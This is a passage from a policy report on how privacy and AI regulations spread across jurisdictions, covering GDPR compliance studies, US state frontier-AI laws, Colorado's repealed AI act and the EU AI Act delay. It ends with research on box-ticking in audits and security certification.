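Costs that do not grow with the number of decisions do not affect the comparison. If the strict regime also required a $1 million security review of the software, the company would pay for it once and could use the reviewed software in the lenient market at no extra cost. Companies should therefore be more likely to extend rules to other markets when those rules impose mainly fixed costs than when they require staff time on every case.

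Frankenreiter draws two predictions from this reasoning. Other things equal, small companies should be more likely than large ones to apply the strict rule everywhere, because they have fewer customers in lenient markets and so the extra cost is smaller. Among companies of similar size, those that do most of their business in the strict market should be more likely to apply its rule everywhere.

A company has a harder choice when the regimes it must follow only partly overlap, because a single process has to meet all their requirements combined. Suppose it operates in five places, and each requires one measure that the others don't, costing $1 per decision. A single process would apply all five measures to every decision, at $5 per decision. Separate processes would cost $1 per decision, plus $400,000 a year for each version after the first. With 50,000 decisions a year in each place, the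 single process costs $1.25 million a year and separate ones cost $1.85 million. With 100,000 in each place, the single process costs $2.5 million and separate ones cost $2.1 million.

In this example, a single process and separate processes cost the same at 400,000 decisions in total. That figure would not change if the same business were spread over three such places or ten, because each added regime raises the cost of both options in the same proportion. So having more regimes doesn't by itself favour a single process, at least when their requirements don't overlap. Overlap does favour it, because the combined requirements then contain fewer measures.

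Companies may also follow strict rules everywhere for reasons that have little to do with the cost of separate versions. Some customers will pay more for better protection, and a company may hope to persuade its own government that new laws are unnecessary. A company may instead stop selling in the strict market and keep a single, lenient process.

### What companies promised after the GDPR

Privacy law is a good test of this reasoning. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, it was much stricter than American privacy law, which in most industries let companies use customers' data as they liked if they described their practices accurately. A company that complied with the GDPR would mostly comply with American law too, so there was an obvious strictest rule to follow. The GDPR does not generally cover an American company's dealings with customers in the United States, so extending its protections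 to them was largely voluntary. Google and Facebook announced new policies for users everywhere that spring, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect.

Frankenreiter examined whether other companies did the same, using the privacy policies of 693 websites, collected weekly where possible for two years from November 2017. The sample included 357 popular American sites, with German and British sites for comparison. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, the American sites added almost 20% more text to their policies on average, far more than at any other time. But between April and July 2018, 133 of the 357 added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook.

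Longer policies do not necessarily give Americans more rights, so the study also had people read 150 of the American policies and check each against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data erased. By October 2018, the average policy met 2.98 of the nine for European users and 1.23 for American users. Ten of the 150 sites met more than half the requirements for Americans, while 52 did so for Europeans. Frankenreiter concluded that most American online services treat the two groups differently.

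*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) appears to reach the opposite result. It compared the policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of firms used the same policy for both. The sample covered 177 firms in various industries, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers.

The samples explain part of the disagreement. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites facing both markets, while Frankenreiter's American sample included popular sites whether or not they sought European customers. When Frankenreiter looked only at the 67 services with separate American and European policies in the data, the gap between the two groups remained. The European policies gained more new text on average, and in 33 of the 67 cases the difference was at least five percentage points. But these services already ran a separate site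 for Europe, so they were probably better equipped than most to treat Europeans differently.

More importantly, we can't tell from the 75% figure how many firms gave Americans and Europeans the same rights, because a company can offer different rights to different users within a single policy. In 2018, Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but offered the rights to see, correct or delete personal data only to users in the European Economic Area, a difference that a comparison of policy texts would miss.

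A company can also keep a single policy but reword it so that it no longer promises everyone the same treatment. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their data. By January 2019 the policy allowed this only "in certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter's conclusion also needs qualifying. It fits the sites that strengthened their policies during 2018, most of which reserved at least some of the new rights for Europeans. But only 58 of the full 150 sites promised Europeans more than Americans. At least 82 of the other 92 met fewer than half of the nine requirements for either group, so they treated both groups alike by promising little to either. The 92 may also include services like Amazon, which put its new European terms in a separate policy on its European sites and did not change its American policy.

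Few websites adopted GDPR-style policies worldwide, but four of the five largest online services did, so the strict rule may have reached a large share of American internet users.

### Why some companies extended the rules

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis conclude that cost explains their results. Firms were more likely to extend the terms that were cheaper to honour, as Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law. They found no support for the idea that firms did so for fear of EU penalties if their American policy ended up applying to Europeans. The strongest predictor was whether the firm had an office in the EU. They suggest that European compliance staff persuade their American colleagues that the GDPR matters.

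There may also be a simpler legal reason. The GDPR covers data handled in connection with the activities of an office in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The limits of this rule were unclear in 2018, so a firm with a Dublin office might reasonably have wondered whether its American customers were covered.

Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their protections, and found little support for it. Sites with more European visitors were not significantly more likely to give everyone the same rights, although a sample of 70 could easily miss a moderate effect. Larger sites were more likely to adopt uniform terms, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The estimated probability was 24% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and 40% for one with 113 million. For a dating site with 22 million visits, it was 81%.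 Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Americans from Europeans, but their customers care a lot about privacy.

The two studies measured different costs. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's result concerns the extra cost of strictness, and it makes sense that firms extend stricter protections to everyone when doing so costs little. Frankenreiter's results suggest that separate treatment is cheap for rights such as deletion, since a company can restrict them to Europeans with one sentence in its policy and a check on the user's address. Companies that still treat everyone alike in such cases probably do so for other reasons, such as reputation.

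### What companies did in practice

All of this concerns what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed thought companies rarely treated customers better than their policies said. Some companies treated them worse. In 2018 Facebook told users everywhere that it would use facial recognition only if they turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was on by default for many Americans. That was among the allegations behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

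Web trackers give a more direct view of behaviour. These are the outside services, such as advertising networks, that a site contacts when someone loads a page. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and estimated the drop in the number of outside domains each site contacted immediately after the GDPR took effect.

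| Location of the site | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row supports a Brussels effect, because those sites had no legal duty to change, but the effect is small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% drop amounts to one domain fewer on roughly every third site. The drop had also reversed by November 2018, when sites with no connection to the EU were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. The study had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so the law's effect can't be fully separated from that of other events. For example, cookie use fell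 again that autumn after Apple and the makers of Firefox began blocking trackers.

In a later study, researchers visited 525 globally popular websites from ten locations, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. Visitors from Germany and Spain encountered about half as many trackers as visitors from outside the EU. Sites averaged 4.2 trackers for visitors from Germany and 11.7 for visitors from California.

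About 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every location, as the Brussels effect predicts. A similar share never showed one, and most of the remaining sites showed one only to visitors from the EU. The researchers call this a "Brussels shield", because the law protects Europeans and has no effect on everyone else. Connections to trackers are only a rough measure of data collection, since the tracking company may discard the data it receives.

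Frankenreiter had expected rules on a site's structure, such as its use of outside services, to be harder to confine to Europe than rules on users' rights. The newer results suggest that this difficulty has shrunk. Many sites now buy their cookie banners from a few specialist vendors such as OneTrust, and software that shows a banner only to certain visitors makes it cheap to treat them differently. The cost of separate versions in the comparison above therefore falls once someone sells a product that handles the differences.

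The same study shows why companies may not follow the law that is strictest on paper. South Korea's law requires consent for tracking much as the GDPR does, yet only 1.8% of the most popular Korean sites showed a cookie banner, and 76% contacted at least one tracker. Korean regulators bring only occasional cases. A deployer looking for the strictest regime is likely to give more weight to the one whose regulator checks compliance.

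### What AI deployers are likely to do

In the privacy studies, companies chose between one strict regime and almost nothing. An AI deployer usually faces several partial regimes, as the hiring example showed, and must decide duty by duty. Whether it applies a duty beyond where it is required should depend on the two costs being compared, which vary a lot. The predictions below are based only on this reasoning.

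| Duty | Cost of treating places differently | Cost of extending it to lenient places | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's design or training data | High: two models to build, test and update | Low, unless the model becomes less accurate or less attractive to buyers | One version everywhere |
| Testing and documenting the model itself | High if it means a second model | Almost none, since the results describe the model wherever it runs | One version everywhere |
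| Testing results on local applicants | None: the company runs no test elsewhere | Moderate: new data and analysis for each place | Only where required |
| Notices | Low: different text on each page | Low | Either |
| Explaining rejections | Low: a letter chosen by address | Staff time on each case | Only where required |
| Human review and appeals | Low: the system sends some cases to a reviewer | Staff time on each case | Only where required |

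The volume at which a company saves money by applying a strict rule only where required can vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that each review costs $3 and that sending only some applicants' cases to a reviewer adds $20,000 a year in overhead. Limiting review to the places that require it saves money once the company handles about 6,700 cases a year elsewhere. Now suppose a second model costs $400,000 a year to maintain and the stricter design adds 10 cents to each decision. Keeping two models saves money only above 4 million decisions a year in lenient places, and few employers come close to that.

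On this reasoning, an applicant in a place with lenient rules would often benefit from a model tested to European standards but get no explanation or chance to appeal. Someone in Chicago might be ranked by the same model as someone in Hamburg but have no right to ask a person to review the result.

A vendor can vary an AI product by market, for example by switching off a banned add-on, such as emotion scoring, for German customers while still selling it elsewhere. In an article for the online magazine ProMarket, Frankenreiter suggests that digital products may be easier to customise than physical ones such as cars. That seems true of features built around a model, but less so of the model's training, which a vendor would have to repeat to produce a second version.

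Providers usually make this choice for the model itself, because they decide how many versions to sell. Deployers still decide who gets an explanation or an appeal. A logistics company may use a model in Illinois that meets EU standards because its vendor offers nothing else. A few large providers could affect many deployers this way, much as the largest online services brought GDPR-style terms to many users.

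Early forecasts disagreed on how far the AI Act's influence would spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, judged from the draft law that companies would probably change some products they sold outside Europe. They thought this most likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. That fits the cost comparison for model design, where a provider can spread the cost of one strict version over customers worldwide.

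The same year, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited Brussels effect. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also argues that the EU's influence over AI rules will be limited. The two sides may expect different parts of the Act to matter most. A forecast about testing and documentation could be right even if companies outside Europe adopted none of the Act's duties towards the people their systems affect.

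Events since 2022 have not settled the question. After the EU adopted the AI Act, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* judged it too soon to say whether the Act had become a worldwide standard. The delay to the Act's high-risk duties has since postponed an answer. Unfinished technical standards helped cause the delay, and they also suggest a weakness in regulatory capacity, one of Bradford's five conditions.

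Some effects could still appear before the duties apply. The delay came less than a month before the original deadline, so a provider that had prepared for that deadline would already have paid for much of its testing and redesign. It would gain little by undoing that work for customers outside Europe. If a provider had expected the delay and waited, its customers in both Illinois and Germany would still be using the old version.

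## Are AI laws converging, and on whose standard?

An applicant in Chicago may get the same protection as one in Hamburg because a company chose to apply one rule to both, or because lawmakers in both places wrote the same rule. A company can take back what it offered voluntarily, as Airbnb did when it narrowed its promise to erase any user's data, whereas a statutory right lasts until the legislature changes it. Matching laws also save companies the cost of running separate versions of their systems, whether the shared standard is strict or lenient.

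Since 2025, American lawmakers have converged most on rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The broadest state law on organisations that use AI was scrapped before it took effect.

### Three states and one template

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt to regulate "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, returned the next year with Senate Bill 53, which concentrated on transparency and left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as developers' liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further after the technology industry lobbied against it (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy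 Forum, *California's SB 53*).

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each company chooses its own methods and can be penalised for not following them. The law therefore standardises what developers disclose but largely lets them decide how safe their models must be.

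New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, so it might have applied to some that California's revenue test leaves out.

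Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and made much of the text match SB 53 word for word.

Hochul gave no public reason for the change. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suggest in *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that California's approach looked less likely to provoke the industry. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the change an example of the "Sacramento Effect". In David Vogel's account of the California effect, companies already under strict rules had a reason to lobby for the same rules elsewhere. Here, however, California's law was the more lenient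 of the two, and New York loosened its own to match.

Illinois, by contrast, added a requirement that no other state has: a yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, after legislators had passed it almost unanimously. The rest of the law uses California's definitions and New York's reporting deadline and penalties. The table compares the current laws, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for the two newer ones.

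| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts university research | Same thresholds as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after reasonable belief that one occurred |
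| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

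The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face one.

Unlike the seven hiring regimes, these three laws come close to having a strictest standard. Illinois requires nearly everything that the others do, and all three laws require the same basic facts about an incident. A developer could write one report within 72 hours and satisfy all three states. It would still have to send that report to California's emergency services office, New York's financial regulator, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois, but this duplication adds little work.

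The laws could drift apart again because a separate body now oversees each one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change who counts as a frontier developer. New York's new AI office can write additional reporting and publication rules itself. States may also interpret the same wording differently. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how detailed a framework must be among the choices California still faces.

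Audit rules could also diverge. California passed two laws in 2026 that will set standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from working, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has told a state commission to study licensing auditors. Illinois already has its own requirements for auditors' expertise and independence, so a San Francisco developer may need an auditor who qualifies in both California and Illinois.

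### What the frontier laws do for deployers

None of the three laws places duties on an organisation that only uses a model. The word "deploy" is confusing here because all three use it to mean supplying a model to somebody else. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

A bank that fine-tunes a purchased frontier model on its own loan book probably stays outside the California and New York laws too, because those states count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or plans to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. But similar retraining could make the bank a provider under the EU's AI Act.

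One looser clause in New York's law lets the regulator fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a disclosure statement on file, and Illinois copied the wording almost exactly. Neither law defines a large frontier model. The clause probably doesn't reach a hospital running one on its own servers, because only large developers have a duty to file.

Deployers may benefit indirectly. Developers must publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it, and the largest must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A bank choosing a model could check whether the developer intended it for lending decisions. From 2028, large developers serving Illinois must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but does not certify that its models suit any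 particular use.

Incident reports will help deployers less. They are confidential, and the states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. If a model caused a serious incident at one hospital, these laws would not require its developer to tell other hospitals.

### How Colorado's law fell

Colorado's 2024 AI act followed the EU's approach of grading systems by risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's analysis, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. The act would have applied from June 2026 to organisations that used AI as a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

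The replacement that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 dropped most of the internal duties that the 2024 act placed on deployers. They no longer have to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments or tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. The new law relies instead on notices and on rights for people who receive an unfavourable decision, an approach that Goodwin traces to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

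The new law goes further in other respects. It removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, and it covers tools with less influence on a decision. If the imaginary Massachusetts bank also lent in Colorado, it might have been exempt from the 2024 act, but now it would have to explain its AI-assisted refusals there. The law also divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contract terms that shift it. Goodwin expects this to push both sides into the testing and governance that the legislature stopped requiring. That is plausible for a large lender with lawyers, but a small employer that has never faced a discrimination claim has less reason to pay for tests that aren't required.

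It is harder to say why the 2024 act fell, because several pressures arrived together. The technology industry and Polis had wanted changes for some time, and a bipartisan committee recommended the changes that became law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the act and the Justice Department joined the suit. In the essay *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026), a research professor at George Washington University, credits Trump's order with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas.

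That probably overstates the order's effect. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding money (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The Justice Department had challenged Colorado's act in court, but by joining a company's lawsuit, and only about a month before Polis signed the replacement. Illinois passed its audit law despite the order's threats. Industry opposition better explains the difference between the states. Companies had fought Colorado's act since its passage, whereas Phillips-Robins and Singer thought many were unlikely to lobby hard against transparency rules like California's.

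### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU also retreated in 2026, but by delaying the AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring to December 2027 and its rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Unfinished technical standards were the practical reason for the delay, but officials also had a political one. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) quotes the language of "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" that surrounded the amendment. If the standards were the main problem, the duties should arrive in 2027 largely as written, but if competitiveness was, companies have good reason to expect another delay or a softer law.

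Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, which is good news for anyone who wants the duties to survive. Goodwin treats the delay and Colorado's repeal as parts of one shift away from comprehensive laws, but so far only Colorado has removed the core duties. A deployer that dropped its plans for impact assessments in Colorado would be unwise to do the same in the EU, where the GDPR already requires them for many automated decisions.

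Dunne nonetheless sees American and European law converging. A draft bill in Congress would turn the three states' approach into federal law, and Dunne compares it with the AI Act's high-risk rules because both require checks before a product reaches the market and reports of serious incidents afterwards. They do share these requirements, but the bill covers frontier models, while the high-risk rules cover uses such as ranking job applicants. Passing the bill would therefore not bring American rules on hiring tools any closer to European ones.

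### Will firms follow the strictest state?

Dunne predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies adopted the GDPR worldwide. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly writes of a "de facto national compliance standard" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The prediction is probably right for these laws, though the GDPR is a weak precedent. Frankenreiter found that most American online services limited the new rights to Europeans, although most of the largest ones extended them to others. The better argument is that a developer cannot easily confine these duties to one state. The developer's framework covers all its frontier models, and an auditor examines the company's own procedures. A customer in Texas would therefore use a model from an audited developer even though nobody decided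 to extend Illinois law to Texas. An audit also costs about the same however many customers the developer has.

That reasoning doesn't carry over to duties like Colorado's, which an employer can easily confine to applicants who live there.

The prediction also takes the strictest law as given, but companies lobby against strict bills and sometimes sue. California's SB 1047, New York's original RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 act were each among the most demanding AI measures in the country, and none took effect in that form. The laws that remain are mostly ones the industry could accept. If developers now comply with them nationwide, that would be little evidence of what they would do under a rule they had fought and failed to stop.

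Illinois is the best counterexample, because its legislature raised the standard with little resistance. But the audit duty doesn't start until 2028, which leaves time to amend it. Colorado postponed its 2024 act and then replaced it weeks before it was due to apply.

### Does alignment on frontier models prove the patchwork manageable?

Citing New York's alignment with California, Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that frontier models had not faced the flood of contradictory laws that opponents of state regulation had warned of. Nor did developers face the heavy extra burden that supporters of a single federal law had predicted. Illinois has since passed a law that contradicts neither state's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*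 (2026) explains that all three laws also let a developer meet some duties by complying with an approved federal standard.

The technology industry looks at a much larger set of laws. By Dunne's count, state legislatures considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and nearly 150 became law. An official of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that 2026 had brought even more bills. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology firms. The release warns of differing definitions, obligations and enforcement. Nearly 100 of the year's bills concern chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

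These totals exaggerate the problem for any one company. Only about one bill in eight passed in 2025, and many of the resulting laws won't concern a given deployer. The association also wants a national standard, so it has an interest in making state laws look chaotic. Still, its complaint fits deployers better than the optimistic Carnegie analysis, which covers only frontier rules. In the hiring example, 16 of the 26 duties were inconsistent with one another. A retailer with a customer service chatbot in 20 states gains almost nothing from the agreement between California, New York and Illinois on frontier rules.

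Laws on uses have become more alike in the protections they give people. Colorado's new act and California's privacy rules both provide notice, an explanation and, in many cases, a way to reach a human reviewer. But their drafters didn't copy each other's text, so companies have to reconcile different deadlines and exemptions. The frontier laws are easy to satisfy together because legislators reused the same definitions, down to the exact number of computing operations.

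## When do audits and certificates become box-ticking?

Of the three frontier laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit. That audit, like New York City's bias audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, helps only if the auditor's report matches what the company does. It becomes box-ticking when the company obtains the report and carries on as before.

### How the paperwork comes apart from the practice

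Suppose the imaginary bank from the first section must ensure that its screening model treats ethnic groups fairly. Its overseers cannot watch every loan decision, and rejected applicants rarely learn who got a loan instead. The overseers therefore ask for evidence of process, such as a testing policy, committee minutes and a signed validation report.

This evidence costs less than the work it describes. Suppose that testing the model properly costs $180,000 a year on top of the paperwork, and that a bank caught skipping the tests would lose $500,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is $50,000, and box-ticking saves the bank $130,000 a year. In general it pays when:

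cost of the practice > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Few managers do this sum. More often a deadline arrives, somebody updates last year's report, and no one asks whether the tests took place.

An outside auditor should make violations more likely to be caught, but the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors made far fewer false reports of compliance, and their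 plants cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's AI governance.

Box-ticking can persist without anyone lying. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because outsiders expect and approve of them. Carrying out the policies disrupts daily work, so organisations "decouple" policy from practice and avoid looking closely at the gap.

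Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, put more of the blame on legal institutions. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Over time judges came to treat these structures as a sign that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped set the standard that courts applied to them.

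The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that box-ticking starts with the method of auditing. Auditors cannot inspect everything, so they check an organisation's own system of controls, and the organisation reshapes its work to suit the audit. When an audited organisation fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing. ISO/IEC 42001 certification also relies on checking an organisation's own system of controls.

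Ari Waldman applied Edelman's argument to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies hand vague privacy duties to compliance staff and software vendors, who turn them into checklists, assessments and stored records. A vendor that sells "GDPR compliance" therefore helps decide what the GDPR means in practice. AI deployers are likely to buy similar products.

These accounts show how box-ticking can arise, but not how common it is. Some structures created for show also come to have a real effect. A compliance officer may take the job seriously, and a written policy gives employees something to cite when they object to a launch.

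Evidence on frequency is hard to read because several different situations look alike from outside.

| Situation | What the overseer receives | What the company does | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-ticking | Complete evidence | Little of what the evidence describes | Testing the practice itself |
| Weak test | A genuine pass | Runs a system with faults the tester missed or excused | A better test, or a different tester |
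| Gap in the standard | Complete and accurate evidence | All that the standard asks, which leaves a risk uncovered | A better standard |
| Non-compliance | Nothing, or false statements | Breaks the rule | Enforcement |
| Narrow definition | Nothing, lawfully | Stays outside the rule | A wider definition |

### Six scanners and a faulty shop

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested auditors in the card payment industry by giving them something known to be faulty. Five card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council that writes a security standard for everyone who handles card data. Shops must show their bank that they comply. Only the larger ones need an on-site audit, so most online shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a remote scan by a company they choose and pay.

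The researchers built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could detect. The council's rules required shops to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers ordered scans from six companies and, for each, fixed only what the company demanded until it certified the shop.

| Scanner | Listed price | Approved by the council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop | Of those, found but excused |
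|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4, but the two ran on the same infrastructure and gave the same results.

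Some of these failures came from the difficulty of the task. Flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a shop's database are hard to find from outside, and only one of four general website scanners the researchers also tried found any. But all six companies noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, and only two demanded a fix, even though the council's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure. A scanning company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to be lenient, although the experiment did not test motives and covered only six companies.

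Rahaman and colleagues ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live shopping sites and found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of them. They assumed the sites held certificates, since banks require them, but did not confirm this. Some sites may have been plainly non-compliant, with banks that never read their reports. The 86% figure also combines serious flaws with lesser ones. The most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was not checking whether scripts loaded from other companies had been altered. About 14% sent sensitive information unencrypted.

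Many shop owners in this position pay for a scan and believe the result, so they are not box-ticking. The weakness is in the scanners, and perhaps in banks that accept a certificate without checking what it is based on.

### Full compliance with a flawed standard

Companies that meet every requirement of a security standard can still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American security standards line by line, looking for what could go wrong even with perfect compliance. The standards cover tax data, card payments and the electricity grid. They listed 148 problems and showed 49 of them to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three.

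The tax standard, for example, covered how to restore a system from backups after an attack but did not require organisations to check first whether the attacker had reached the backups too. It also required passwords to expire regularly, which leads people to write them down. An organisation that followed the standard could end up less secure than one that used its own judgement.

All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. Some companies respond by tightening their security just before an audit and neglecting it afterwards. Others redraw their networks so that auditors have less to examine, which the card standard allows because it covers only the part of a network that holds card data. The retailer Target received its card-security certificate in September 2013 and lost the details of 40 million cards in a breach that November. This single case doesn't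 show how often certified companies suffer breaches, and the researchers did not measure that.

### Hospitals that bought security and were still breached

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied breach rates at American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Their sample reached 5,882 hospitals by the final year, about 80% of the country's total, and they matched the hospitals to 938 data breaches. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used.

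Hospitals with more security technology had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A statistical model then sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In one group, more technology went with a growing risk, while in the other the risk rose at first and then levelled off. By 2013 the groups' estimated yearly risks differed by about 38 percentage points.

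The first group contained more small, old, for-profit and religious hospitals, and fewer teaching hospitals and members of large chains. Angst and colleagues called these hospitals "symbolic" adopters because they had bought security tools without building them into their daily work. The label fits Meyer and Rowan's theory. Large chains have more money to integrate the tools properly, and regulators and journalists watch them more closely. An earlier study that Angst and colleagues cite found that hospitals under active inspection were more likely to put quality programmes into real use.

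But nobody observed what the hospitals did with their tools. The researchers used a model to infer from breaches which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they could hardly have found that symbolic adopters had good breach records. An old, underfunded hospital might be breached often because its computers are old, even if its staff are sincere. Intrusion detection could also increase a hospital's number of known breaches by revealing ones that other hospitals would miss. When a hospital chain reported a breach, the researchers counted all its member hospitals as breached, which partly explains why they found more than twice as many affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010 as an earlier study had.

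The symbolic group must also be small, because only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013. A group with a yearly risk of 38% or more could therefore contain at most about one hospital in 18. If the model is right, a few hospitals got very little from their security spending, while the risk held steady for most.

### Does certification reduce incidents?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme built on five technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. A company can get the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. The "Plus" version adds independent testing of the company's systems.

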